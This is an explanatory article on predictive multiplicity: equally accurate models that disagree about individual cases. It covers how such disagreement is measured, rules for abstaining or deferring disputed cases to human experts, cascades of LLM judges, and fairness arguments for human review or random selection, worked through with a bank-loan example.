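# Handing decisions to human experts when predictive models disagree: the reasons, the evidence and how people judge it

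## What does it mean for equally good models to disagree about one person?

A bank can train a predictive model, a program that finds patterns in the records of past borrowers and uses them to guess whether a new applicant will repay. Hospitals use similar models to flag disease, and prison services use them to estimate who will reoffend. If the bank trains two models, it may find that both are right about nine borrowers in ten, but that the first accepts an applicant whom the second rejects. People usually choose between models by comparing their accuracy, which doesn't help here because the two are equally accurate.

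Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models with similar overall accuracy that give different predictions for the same individual. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) treats this as a problem of justification. A bank can tell a rejected applicant that its model is accurate, but it can't so easily explain why it used that model when an equally accurate one would have approved her loan. A case on which such models disagree is called a disputed case, and one proposal is to hand these cases to a human expert, such as a loan officer or a doctor.

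The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Later writers made "similar accuracy" precise by defining a Rashomon set. It contains every model of a given kind with an error rate of at most L* + ε, where L* is the error rate of the best model of that kind and ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses.

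The margin is a judgement call. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, advise making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use, since a model that is slightly worse on past records may do slightly better on new people. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, find the usual definition too narrow. It typically fixes the data and the kind of model in advance, although developers choose those too, and it compares models by a single measure of error. They would put two models in the same set if both perform similarly on every measure that matters for the task.

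### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation comes from the data. A bank's records cover the people who happened to borrow from it, and a different batch of borrowers would have produced a different model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) isolates this source of variation and shows that it remains even when fitting involves no chance, so that the same data always give the same model.

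The rest comes from the developer's choices. Black and colleagues describe model-building as a series of choices about which facts about a person to use, which past cases to train on, what type of model to build, and which random numbers to start from. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on the subject, sort such choices by how much thought goes into them. Developers make some to get a known effect, such as picking a simple model because people can read it. They make others by convention, because everybody uses that method. Others are arbitrary, and the standard example is the random seed, the number a computer uses to start generating random numbers. Most real choices mix the three. The seed is especially awkward for the bank because it has nothing to do with lending but can still determine who gets a loan.

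### A thousand applicants

Suppose the bank tests two yes-or-no models, A and B, on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Each model gets 100 applicants wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. That leaves 60 applicants whom only A gets wrong and 60 whom only B gets wrong. Both models get the other 840 right.

When there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. So A and B agree on the 40 cases they both get wrong and the 840 they both get right, and disagree on the remaining 120. A is right about 60 of these and B is right about the other 60.

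The disputed cases split evenly however many errors the models make, as long as both make the same number. If A and B each make *e* errors, *s* of them shared, then A alone is wrong on *e* − *s* cases and B alone is wrong on another *e* − *s*. Together these are all 2(*e* − *s*) disputed cases, so each model is right on exactly half of them.

If the bank uses only model A, it makes 100 errors: the 40 that both models make and 60 on the disputed applicants. If it instead tosses a coin for each disputed applicant, it can also expect 100 errors, though the total for any one batch will typically be five or six higher or lower. Model A is therefore no more accurate than a coin on the disputed applicants. On the other 880, the models are right more than 95% of the time, and the bank would still use their predictions.

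This result requires the models to be equally accurate on the cases in question. If B made 110 errors and still shared 40 with A, they would disagree on 130 cases, with A right on 70 and B on 60, so the disputed cases would contain the entire difference in their accuracy. The result also requires that there be only two possible answers. With three possible diagnoses, both models can be wrong in different ways, so neither is right in some disputed cases. Even when both conditions hold, the even split describes the 120 disputed cases as a group and doesn't mean that each applicant has a 50% chance of either outcome. A loan officer with relevant information that neither model has might get 80 of them right, while a careless one might get 50.

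Comparing A with B will not reveal the 40 shared errors, because the models agree on those applicants. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that consistency does not imply correctness, and that a system which calls in an expert only when models disagree will miss such errors.

More accurate models have less room to disagree, because two models can give a person different predictions only if at least one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues prove that replacing the best model with another in the Rashomon set can change at most a share of predictions equal to twice the best model's error rate plus the margin. With a 10% error rate and no margin, that is 200 applicants in 1,000, a limit the models reach only if they share no errors. But Black and colleagues warn against expecting greater accuracy to reduce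 disagreement much in practice. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are more sensitive to chance variations in training. Models have to converge as they approach the best predictor possible in principle, but real ones are usually far enough from it that a gain in accuracy can increase disagreement.

### Measuring disagreement

With two models, counting disputed cases is easy. A Rashomon set may contain thousands, and researchers use several measures that answer rather different questions.

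Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of this disagreement. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one good model disagrees with the chosen one. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer swapped the chosen model for another good one. They illustrate the difference with 100 data points in four groups of 25 and four equally accurate models, each of which gets a different group wrong. Any two of the models disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But on every point, one model is wrong and the other three are right, so ambiguity is 100%.

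Ambiguity is a worst-case measure. For each person in the data, Marx and colleagues build the most accurate model that is forced to give that person the opposite answer. If the model's error falls within the margin, the person counts as ambiguous. This is a sensible way to find out who *could* have had a different answer, but it is less informative about who was likely to, since a developer might never have come across the model that gives that answer.

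Self-consistency fills that gap. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models drawn at random from those a training procedure could produce agree on a given case. To estimate it they train many models on resampled versions of the same data and count the votes. If *B* models split into *B*₀ votes for no and *B*₁ for yes, the estimate is

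1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The measure of agreement is 1 when the models vote unanimously. Among 100 models, it is about 0.82 for a 90–10 split and about 0.5, its minimum, for a 50–50 split. In the paper's opening illustration, 100 models all agree about one defendant but are split over another. Choosing one of those models to use would make no difference to the first defendant, but would in effect be an undisclosed lottery for the second.

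Their models are whatever the procedure produces, without a check that each is as good as the best, so self-consistency in this sense is not strictly a property of a Rashomon set. Like the other measures, it does not show which models are right.

### How common are disputed cases?

The early estimates came mostly from criminal justice. Marx and colleagues studied eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. They found that between 4% and 53% of people could receive conflicting predictions from models that were at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one. On data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. The best model on that data was wrong about a third of the time, which left plenty of room for models to disagree.

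The same paper also reports a cruder search, which fitted 1,100 variants of a standard statistical model instead of searching exhaustively. That search found ambiguity of 10% and discrepancy of 7% on the COMPAS data. A low figure in any such study may only mean that the search missed models that disagree.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended the measures to models that give a risk score instead of a yes or no. They counted a person as ambiguous if some model within 1% of the best changed that person's score by at least 20 percentage points. By this definition, 35.3% of cases were ambiguous in a mammography dataset, 51.4% in the COMPAS data on rearrest and 95.8% in a dataset on apnea. The discrepancy, which is the largest share of people whose scores any single good model changed by that much, was only 1.2% in the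 apnea dataset. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) sampled 100 good models, using a looser margin, and reported conflicting predictions for 38% of COMPAS cases.

Cooper and colleagues compared the predictions of many models of one common type on the COMPAS data. For about half the people, self-consistency was below 0.7, which means the models split roughly 82 to 18 or closer. For nearly a quarter, they split about evenly.

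More recent work finds anything from very few disputed cases to about half. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports a range from 1.2% to 50% in medical imaging, depending on the task and the type of model. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built models for Catalan prisons and found that two good ones drawn at random agree 91% of the time. There is no single true rate, because the results depend on how hard the outcome is to predict, how wide a margin the researchers allow, how thoroughly they search for models and what they count as a conflict.

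Some people are more exposed to this disagreement than others. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that people are most exposed when they are both unusual and close to the line between yes and no, and that members of a minority group are more exposed when their pattern differs from the majority's. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic defendants, 49% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants. Marx and colleagues, using COMPAS data on *violent* rearrest, found ambiguity of 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. Which group is more affected appears to vary with the task.

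### Two kinds of fairness

The rejected applicant might complain that the result was unfair or that the way of reaching it was unfair. The first complaint concerns outcome fairness and the second concerns procedural fairness, and each can be judged separately. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) call outcome fairness "distributional". They observe in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that scholars have mostly located the harm of multiplicity in procedural fairness.

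Suppose the applicant would have defaulted. Her complaint about the outcome is then weak, since the bank refused a loan that would have gone bad. Her complaint about the procedure is just as strong, because her answer depended on which of two equally good models the bank happened to have, and the bank may not even have known there was a second. Outcome fairness becomes an issue across many applicants, because two models with the same accuracy can distribute their refusals and mistakes quite differently between men and women, or among ethnic groups.

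Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. An arbitrary choice is unconsidered, perhaps made without any awareness of choosing, while a random choice is one that somebody deliberately leaves to chance. Keeping model A out of habit is arbitrary in this sense, and tossing a coin is random. The two methods are equally accurate on the disputed cases, so anyone who thinks one is fairer must be relying on something other than accuracy.

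### Six ways to settle a disputed case

Meyer and colleagues describe six ways to handle a case on which two good models disagree. The table shows each one applied to the bank's 120 disputed applicants.

| Way of settling the case | What the bank does | Right answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one model | Follows A and ignores B | 60 |
| Build a more complex model | Trains a new model and follows that | Depends on the new model |
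| Draw lots | Leaves the answer to chance | 60 on average |
| Default to the favourable answer | Lends | As many as would repay |
| Default to the unfavourable answer | Refuses | As many as would default |
| Ask a human expert | Lets a loan officer decide | Depends on the officer |

The two defaults are not tied to 60, which may seem odd given that each model is. Say that 80 of the 120 would repay. A wants to lend to 40 of the disputed applicants, 30 of whom would repay, and B wants to lend to the other 80, of whom 50 would. Counting correct refusals as well, each model is right about 60 people. Lending to everybody is right about 80, and refusing everybody about 40. (Right answers are not the same thing as money, of course: one default may cost the bank more than several good loans earn.)

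Those figures also show how a more complex model might do better. A is right about three quarters of the applicants whom it alone would accept, and B is right about five eighths of those whom it alone would accept, so each model captures something the other misses. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) includes a method based on this idea. The method takes the two models that disagree most, finds the cases where one scores people higher than the other, uses held-out records to check which model did worse on those cases, and corrects that model. In the paper's experiments, repeating these steps sharply reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed competitive. Meyer and colleagues are less enthusiastic about combining models to predict how people will behave. They note that the gain in accuracy is often small and that a single merged answer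 hides the disagreement from anyone who might want to challenge it.

They leave out a seventh option, which is to pick the fairest of the good models. Their reason is that definitions of fairness conflict, so the fairest model is not well defined.

Researchers often propose that a system should withhold its answer when models disagree, but Meyer and colleagues point out that they rarely explain what happens next. If no loan officer then reviews the application, the applicant does not get the loan, and the bank has in effect rejected them by default.

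## How does a system decide which cases go to a human?

Abstention means that a system withholds its prediction on a case, whether or not a human then decides it. Deferral means that the system abstains and a human expert then decides the case. Selective friction, which shows the human an uncertain prediction together with a warning, is neither, because it withholds nothing. Abstention and deferral both need a rule for choosing the cases. The simplest rule for the bank is to send the loan officer every applicant on whom models A and B disagree. She then gets 120 of the 1,000 applicants, and the models handle the other 880.

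The models are right about 840 of those 880. If the officer is right about a share *h* of the 120 disputed cases, overall accuracy is

(840 + 120*h*) / 1,000.

At *h* = 0.7, accuracy is 92.4%. At 0.5 it is 90%, the same as model A alone. At 0.4 it is 88.8%, so the bank would have paid for 120 reviews and made 12 more errors than if it had used only that model. An officer who never made a mistake would raise accuracy only to 96%, because she would not see the 40 cases that both models get wrong.

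The officer still only has to be right more than half the time to improve on model A in the disputed cases. If the bank gave her 120 applicants at random instead, model A would judge about 108 of them correctly on average, so she would have to be right 90% of the time to match it. Disputed cases may be hard for people too, and how clinicians behave when a system abstains has to be studied empirically.

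### Taking a vote

With two models, one unusual model is enough to make a case disputed. Cooper and colleagues use many more, usually 101, trained on resampled records. Their algorithm compares the self-consistency of the models' votes on a new case with a minimum, κ, that the user has chosen. It returns the majority answer if self-consistency is at least κ and abstains otherwise.

They set κ, the minimum self-consistency, at 0.75 in their experiments, which means at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. An ordinary majority vote would accept a split of 60 to 41, which has a self-consistency of about 0.51.

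One test used American census records to predict who has a high income. Single models were wrong about 17% of the time. With the threshold, the error rate was 8% on the cases the system answered and close to 40% on those it withheld, so the rule was good at finding cases where the models were unreliable. It also withheld many cases, especially among men. On the COMPAS data, nearly half of all defendants would fall below the threshold.

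Cooper and colleagues tried a variant in which each of the 101 voters is itself the majority vote of many models, which makes each vote more stable. The variant abstained less often, and at more similar rates for men and women, but its error rate on the cases it answered was 14%.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test. The system counts the models' votes for the top two answers, then calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if training were equally likely to produce a model that votes for either one. If that probability is at most 5%, the system returns the leading answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

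With five models, the system abstains on every case, because even a unanimous vote can't pass this test. If two answers were equally likely, five models would still all agree about 6% of the time, which is too often for the test to rule out chance. The table gives the votes needed to pass the test and the abstention rates Black, Leino and Fredrikson measured for models that differed only in their random seed. German Credit is a small set of loan records, and the other six datasets cover finance, medicine and photographs of clothing.

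| Models | Votes needed to answer | Abstention on German Credit | Abstention on the other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot pass | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29% | 3–6% |
| 15 | 12 | 21% | 2–4% |
| 20 | 15 | 17% | 1–4% |

The test guarantees that, on any given case, the system has at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from the one most models trained by that procedure would give. In practice the selective ensembles did better than this. On German Credit, they never contradicted one another on a case they answered, whereas at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 57% of the test cases.

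The accuracy figures also fit the coin-toss result from the bank. On the German Credit dataset, the 20-model ensembles were right on about 80% of the cases they answered, while a majority vote would have been right on about half of the cases they did not answer.

The more models there are, the smaller the majority needed to pass the test. With 1,000 models, 532 votes are enough, although the other 468 models would have given the applicant the opposite answer. A self-consistency threshold of 0.75 requires agreement from about 85% of the models however many there are. The test establishes which answer most models would give, while self-consistency measures how likely another model is to give a different one. An applicant who complains that her result was luck is complaining about that likelihood, and Cooper and colleagues object to selective ensembles for roughly this reason.

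### Fifteen hundred models of medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues ran the largest medical study of abstention by vote, training 1,500 models. They used five kinds of image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four designs of neural network. For each combination of image type and design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer, making 1,000 models. They used the other 500 to compare a smaller network with a larger one.

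Picking the best copy was nearly impossible. On the breast ultrasounds, accuracy varied by up to 16% between copies of the same network, but with only 156 test images, a difference that large can be due to chance. Only two of the 1,000 models could be distinguished from the best of their group using the main statistical check. Copies that did well on one set of held-out images often did badly on another.

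Lockfisch and colleagues call a prediction unstable if the 50 copies do not all give the same answer. The range given earlier runs from 1.2% for the blood-cell images with one network to 50% for the breast ultrasounds with another. On the retinal scans and the ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one, and its share of images with stable predictions was higher by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other three kinds of image, neither accuracy nor stability differed much between the two. At least for networks that are already very large, these results go against the warning from Black, Raghavan and Barocas that more flexible models tend to disagree more.

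They then grouped the copies into ensembles of two, five and ten. An ensemble answered only if every member agreed, and otherwise the image went to a human. Accuracy on the answered images generally improved, and larger ensembles referred more images.

How many more images a larger ensemble refers depends heavily on the task. An ensemble of two refers the images on which its members disagree, which is between 0.4% and 10.6% of images according to the paper's agreement figures. An ensemble drawn from the 50 copies cannot refer an image on which all 50 agree, so the share of unstable predictions is the most it can refer. Referrals would therefore rise from 0.4% to at most 1.2% for the steadiest blood-cell network, and from 10.6% to as much as 50% for the least steady ultrasound network.

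The remaining answers were usually more repeatable. With one network on the retinal scans, two single copies agreed on 94.6% of images, and two ensembles of ten agreed on 96.2%. On the ultrasounds, agreement fell for two of the four networks, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%. Lockfisch and colleagues regard the ensemble figures as conservative, because a second ensemble may abstain on an image that the first one answers. They describe the unanimity rule as deliberately simple and suggest that a test like the one in selective ensembles may suit a working hospital better. They did not study what doctors do with the images referred to them.

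### Why agreement does not show correctness

The main weakness of all these rules is that they miss the errors the models share, as the chest X-rays show. Two copies of one network disagreed on about 3.3% of the X-ray predictions, but even the best copy was wrong on about 17%. As with the bank's two models, each copy was wrong in about half of the disagreements. That accounts for fewer than two percentage points of its error, so the other copy shared roughly nine in ten of its mistakes. A radiologist who decided every disputed X-ray perfectly would remove only about a tenth of the errors.

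The copies were trained on the same images and labels, so a wrong label or an important detail missing from an image affects all of them. Retraining with a new random seed doesn't fix either problem. Haghighat and colleagues call a case an "outlier" if none of the good models can predict its recorded answer. Some outliers may be clerical errors and others unusual people, and the bank can't use a vote among the models to distinguish them.

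Making the models more varied can help. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger network, the copies began to disagree on some images that they had all got wrong, and a vote can catch those errors. But they also began to disagree on some images that they had all got right. Models that differ in their data and methods as well as their random seeds should expose more of the hidden errors, though they will all still lack any information missing from the records.

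### When one model is unsure

An older approach needs only one model, if that model gives a probability with its answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this approach to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases.

The system should choose whichever costs less on average, answering or referring the case to a human. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost *c*. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *c* and refer the case otherwise. If a review costs the bank a fifth as much as a wrong decision, *c* is 0.2, and every applicant on whom the model is less than 80% confident goes to the officer.

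Chow's rule uses uncertainty, while the voting rules use disagreement, so they can refer different people. Suppose model A gives an applicant a 95% chance of repaying and model B gives her 10%. The models disagree about her, but a bank that uses only model A and applies Chow's rule will lend to her without human review. Now suppose 101 models all give another applicant a 55% chance. No voting rule will refer him because the vote is unanimous, even though every model puts his chance of repaying close to 50%. Black, Leino and Fredrikson cite earlier evidence that a model's confidence may not reflect how consistently other models treat the same case.

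The rule also depends on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. It assumes that consulting the officer has the same cost *c* for every applicant, whether or not the officer knows anything useful about that sort of applicant.

### Learning when the human will do better

Learning to defer removes the fixed fee. David Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts. The version that most later work builds on comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They train two things together: a classifier *h*, which predicts the answer, and a rejector *r*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles the case. The aim is to make as few errors as possible as a team, which they write as minimising

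*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ **1**{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · **1**{*r*(*x*) = 0} + **1**{*m* ≠ *y*} · **1**{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

Here *x* is the information the system has about the case, *y* is the true answer and *m* is the expert's answer. E is the average over cases, and **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the classifier's mistakes when the rejector keeps the case (*r* = 0) and the expert's mistakes when it refers the case (*r* = 1).

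The best possible rejector therefore refers a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right, given *x*, as the classifier's best answer. If the model is 75% confident about an applicant and the officer is right about 80% of similar applicants, the case goes to her. If the model is only 55% confident but she is right about 50% of similar applicants, the case stays with the model. Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 would refer both cases.

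In practice a computer cannot easily minimise *L*, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no hint of which small adjustment would help. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add "refer" to the list of possible answers. The model spreads its probability over yes, no and refer, and training minimises

−log *p*(*y*) − **1**{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(refer).

The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the true answer. The second applies only to training cases that the expert got right, and falls as the model puts more probability on referring them. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this smoother loss leads to the best possible rejector, given enough data and a flexible enough model. An extra setting can reduce the weight on cases the expert gets right, so that training focuses on the ones the expert gets wrong.

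The bank may do better to train its model together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the loan officer, than to train the most accurate model it can and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the officer's. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a constructed example of two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a simple model could handle the smaller one well. A model trained on everybody fits neither group. A model trained together with the rejector can ignore the larger group, because the expert will handle it. Similarly, if the loan officer is excellent with self-employed applicants, the bank's model doesn't need to be good at assessing them.

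If the bank refers only the applicants on whom A and B disagree, the 40 whom both models get wrong never reach the officer. Chow's rule can refer those the model is unsure about. Learning to defer can also refer applicants on whom the models agree confidently, if the officer has judged similar applicants better than the models in the past. To learn this, the system needs past cases with both a known outcome and the officer's own judgement, and the pattern has to show up in the information it has. A bank that has never recorded its officers' judgements separately from its decisions will not have such data.

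### More experts, and what they get to see

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends this scheme to several experts, each with a price. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, start from a model that is already trained and count it as one of the experts. The system then learns a function *r* that assigns each case to one expert, and the loss is the cost of the one it picks:

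Σₖ *c*ₖ(*x*, *y*) · **1**{*r*(*x*) = *k*}.

The cost *c*ₖ can combine a penalty for a wrong answer with a fee for expert *k*'s time. An "expert" in this literature may be a radiologist or a larger, more expensive model.

Training such a system normally requires an opinion from every expert on every training case. With five loan officers and 10,000 old files, that is 50,000 reviews. DeSalvo and colleagues' method consults at most one expert per training case, and does so more often on cases where the remaining candidate assignment rules differ most. It matched the accuracy of standard training with under 40% of the expert queries. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this training altogether and instead bases its referral rule on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one.

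*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and also decides what extra material, if any, to give that expert. Earlier methods took the expert's information as given. The system minimises the expected error plus the fees for the expert and the material. A loan officer who does no better than the model with only the application form may do much better with a full credit report, so whether to consult her depends on what the report costs.

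The mathematics of these losses is still unsettled in places. Mao notes that training on Mozannar and Sontag's loss may not find a combination of model and rejector that makes no errors, even when one is available. Much of the recent theory is about fixing this problem.

### How the threshold sets the workload

Each of these rules has a setting that determines how many cases go to a human. If the bank gets 50,000 applications a year and disputes arise at the same rate as before, its officers will have 6,000 files to review. At half an hour each, that is 3,000 hours, or about two people's full-time work. Cooper and colleagues' threshold would withhold nearly half of the cases in the COMPAS data. If the bank used a threshold that withheld half of its applications, the officers would have 25,000 files to review.

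Two careful analysts could also give the officers quite different workloads by choosing different margins for what counts as a good model. This effect may level off as the margin widens. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50%, and finds that beyond a moderate margin, admitting more models adds little disagreement.

The bank may not need thousands of models to find its disputed cases. Singh and Castillo observe that listing every good model is generally intractable. But in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models came close to the ambiguity measured across about two million, as long as the small sets varied both the data and the models' settings.

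A stricter threshold is worthwhile only if the human does better than the models on the additional cases. Suppose the bank tightens its rule and sends the officers 80 more applicants, about whom the models are right 70% of the time and the officers 65%. The officers then do 80 more reviews, and the bank makes four more errors. A voting rule first refers the cases on which the models are most evenly split. As the rule tightens, it also refers cases that the models handle fairly well, so the human's advantage will tend to shrink unless she also finds those cases easier.

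An expert's accuracy may depend on how many cases she gets, since tired people make mistakes. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes recent systems that are trained with a limit on each expert's workload. A simpler option, selective classification, sets the threshold to match the number of cases the experts can take. This makes staffing predictable, but an applicant's chance of reaching a human then depends on how many officers the bank employs.

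### Language models as judges, and essay scoring

Developers now apply the same methods to language models that grade text, known as "judges", which decide, for example, which of two chatbot replies is better. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) arranges judges in a cascade. Each case starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is below a threshold. To estimate confidence, the method has the judge imitate several human annotators and measures how far the imitations agree, treating more disagreement as more uncertainty. Developers set the threshold using examples that people have already graded, so that the accepted verdicts match human ones at a chosen rate.

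An LLM judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide without calibration. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested taking that confidence at face value, with a target of 85% agreement with humans. On two of the four datasets, this approach missed the target in every run. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also finds that higher confidence becomes a poorer sign of agreement with people when a judge chooses among many candidates instead of two.

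Most of these systems send the case to another machine rather than a human. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a fast judge called Jev, which returns only probabilities, and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. On 1,610 held-out comparisons, the pair was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee, with 31% of cases passed on. On two new, harder sets of comparisons, with new thresholds, the system passed on 74% of cases, so a referral rate measured on one kind of work is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

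Passing a case to a second machine helps only if the second machine can correct the first one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that on the items where the judge Jev made its most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The figure would have been 50.3% if the judges had erred independently. Even with ideal thresholds, the best cascade starting with Jev gained only 2.7 percentage points over the strongest single judge.

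Essay scoring has long compared a person's score with a program's to decide when another person is needed. On the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, a trained reader and a computer program each scored the essay. If the two scores were close, the final score was their average. If they were too far apart, a second reader scored the essay, and the result was based on the two human scores.

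Comparing a person with a machine can catch errors that comparing two machines would miss. Rao and Callison-Burch included essays by learners of English in their tests, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Jev and three language models averaged 0.38 with one another but only 0.18 with the human grades. Calling in a reader only when two of those judges differed would have missed many essays on which they agreed with each other but not with the human grades. However, the GRE's arrangement requires a person to read every essay, including those that cause no disagreement.

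## What are the arguments for a human expert, and for the alternatives?

If model A refuses an applicant whom model B would have approved, the bank can't easily explain to her why it used A. Black and colleagues argue that accuracy was an adequate explanation only because people assumed that one model was the most accurate. When two models tie for most accurate, accuracy explains why the bank rejected worse models, but not why it chose A over B.

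The bank has a partial defence in the legal scholar Pauline Kim's point that nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one particular model over an equally accurate one. Black and colleagues accept this, but reply that nothing requires the bank to judge the applicant by model A either. They also cite a study of 500,000 American credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. If the bureaus had similar information and similar aims, much of that gap was probably due to multiplicity.

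Black and colleagues' remedy is to write down in advance what a model must do besides being accurate. A lender might require it to use only recent banking activity and to approve reliable borrowers at nearly equal rates in every demographic group. Several models may still meet these requirements, so the lender also has to choose and document a way of settling the remaining disagreements. Black and colleagues discuss three: a majority vote, a model drawn at random for each person, and a single model drawn at random for everyone. They don't discuss a human expert. Anyone who wants one has to show what a person would add to a process that is already deliberate and documented.

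### What a human expert might add

The most practical argument for a human expert is that the expert may have information the models lack. A loan officer can phone an employer and learn that a gap in the applicant's income was due to parental leave. But an expert with no extra information is in much the same position as the models. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, report that in one widely used set of American census data, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both a high earner and a low earner. An officer who sees only those characteristics can't tell the two apart either. This problem may be especially severe in disputed cases. In the Catalan prison data, Singh and Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated among people whose scores lay close to the cut-off, where the recorded facts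 give some support to either prediction.

An expert can also give reasons. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, list three uses of an explanation: it discourages decisions based on race or sex, it tells the applicant what to improve, and it lets her correct a false record. Software can do some of this, for example by reporting that she would have got the loan with another $10,000 of income. Multiplicity makes such explanations less convincing. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that gave identical answers for everybody, but one model's explanation pointed to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. An applicant who learns how A reached its answer also still doesn't know why the bank used A. An officer could explain that choice by saying that she had looked at both predictions and that B's ignored the applicant's dependence on a single customer.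 But people also decide on a hunch and find a respectable reason afterwards.

Another argument for a human expert is accountability. The bank can question, retrain or dismiss an officer, but it can't hold a random seed responsible. However, somebody at the bank chose the model and can answer for that choice, especially if the bank has documented it. The officer adds someone who can answer for the individual decision as well as the policy. Her accountability is worth having only if she was free to decide differently and had time to think, since otherwise she only gives the bank someone to blame.

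Finally, an expert can hear the applicant. A hearing is valuable partly because it produces information, which is the first argument again. It also has procedural value, because many people would think it fairer to put their case to someone who could change her mind, even if the answer stayed the same. An officer who reads the file and never contacts the applicant doesn't provide a hearing, and the referral rules in the technical literature include nothing about contacting anyone.

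Applicants' interest in reasons, accountability and a hearing has little to do with whether the models disagree. An applicant whom both models refuse would like these things too, and she needs them more if she is one of the 40 people both models misjudge. Disagreement matters because the officers' time is limited. On the disputed cases model A does no better than chance, so the bank loses nothing by setting its prediction aside.

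### The case for drawing lots

Creel and Hellman doubt that the bank has wronged the refused applicant. They argue that if she calls the decision arbitrary, she can't mean that it followed no rule, because a model is a rule and would produce the same result tomorrow. They think she most plausibly means that the bank's method serves the bank's own purposes badly, but the bank has no duty to her to be good at making money. She does have a grievance if the bank broke a promise about its criteria or refused her because of her race, but then the broken promise or the discrimination wrongs her, not the arbitrariness.

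Their view changes when many lenders decide in the same way. One refusal is a nuisance if she can go to another bank, but if every bank has bought the same software, they will all refuse her. Excluding someone from something as important as credit needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Competition may not help much, because firms that train separate models on the same data can end up making the same mistakes.

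If five banks all use model A, an applicant whom A rejects but another model accepts is refused by all five. If each bank instead tosses its own coin to settle such disagreements, her chance of five refusals is 1 in 32. Each bank can expect as many errors as before, but the errors no longer all fall on the same people.

Creel and Hellman recommend drawing a model at random for each decision from a set of sufficiently good ones, rather than tossing a coin. An applicant whom 70 of 100 models accept then has a 70% chance of acceptance, and if she is accepted, there is a model whose reasons support the result. Black and colleagues would prefer each private lender to draw one model at random and keep it. This also spreads the errors across lenders, but each bank applies the same rule to all its applicants.

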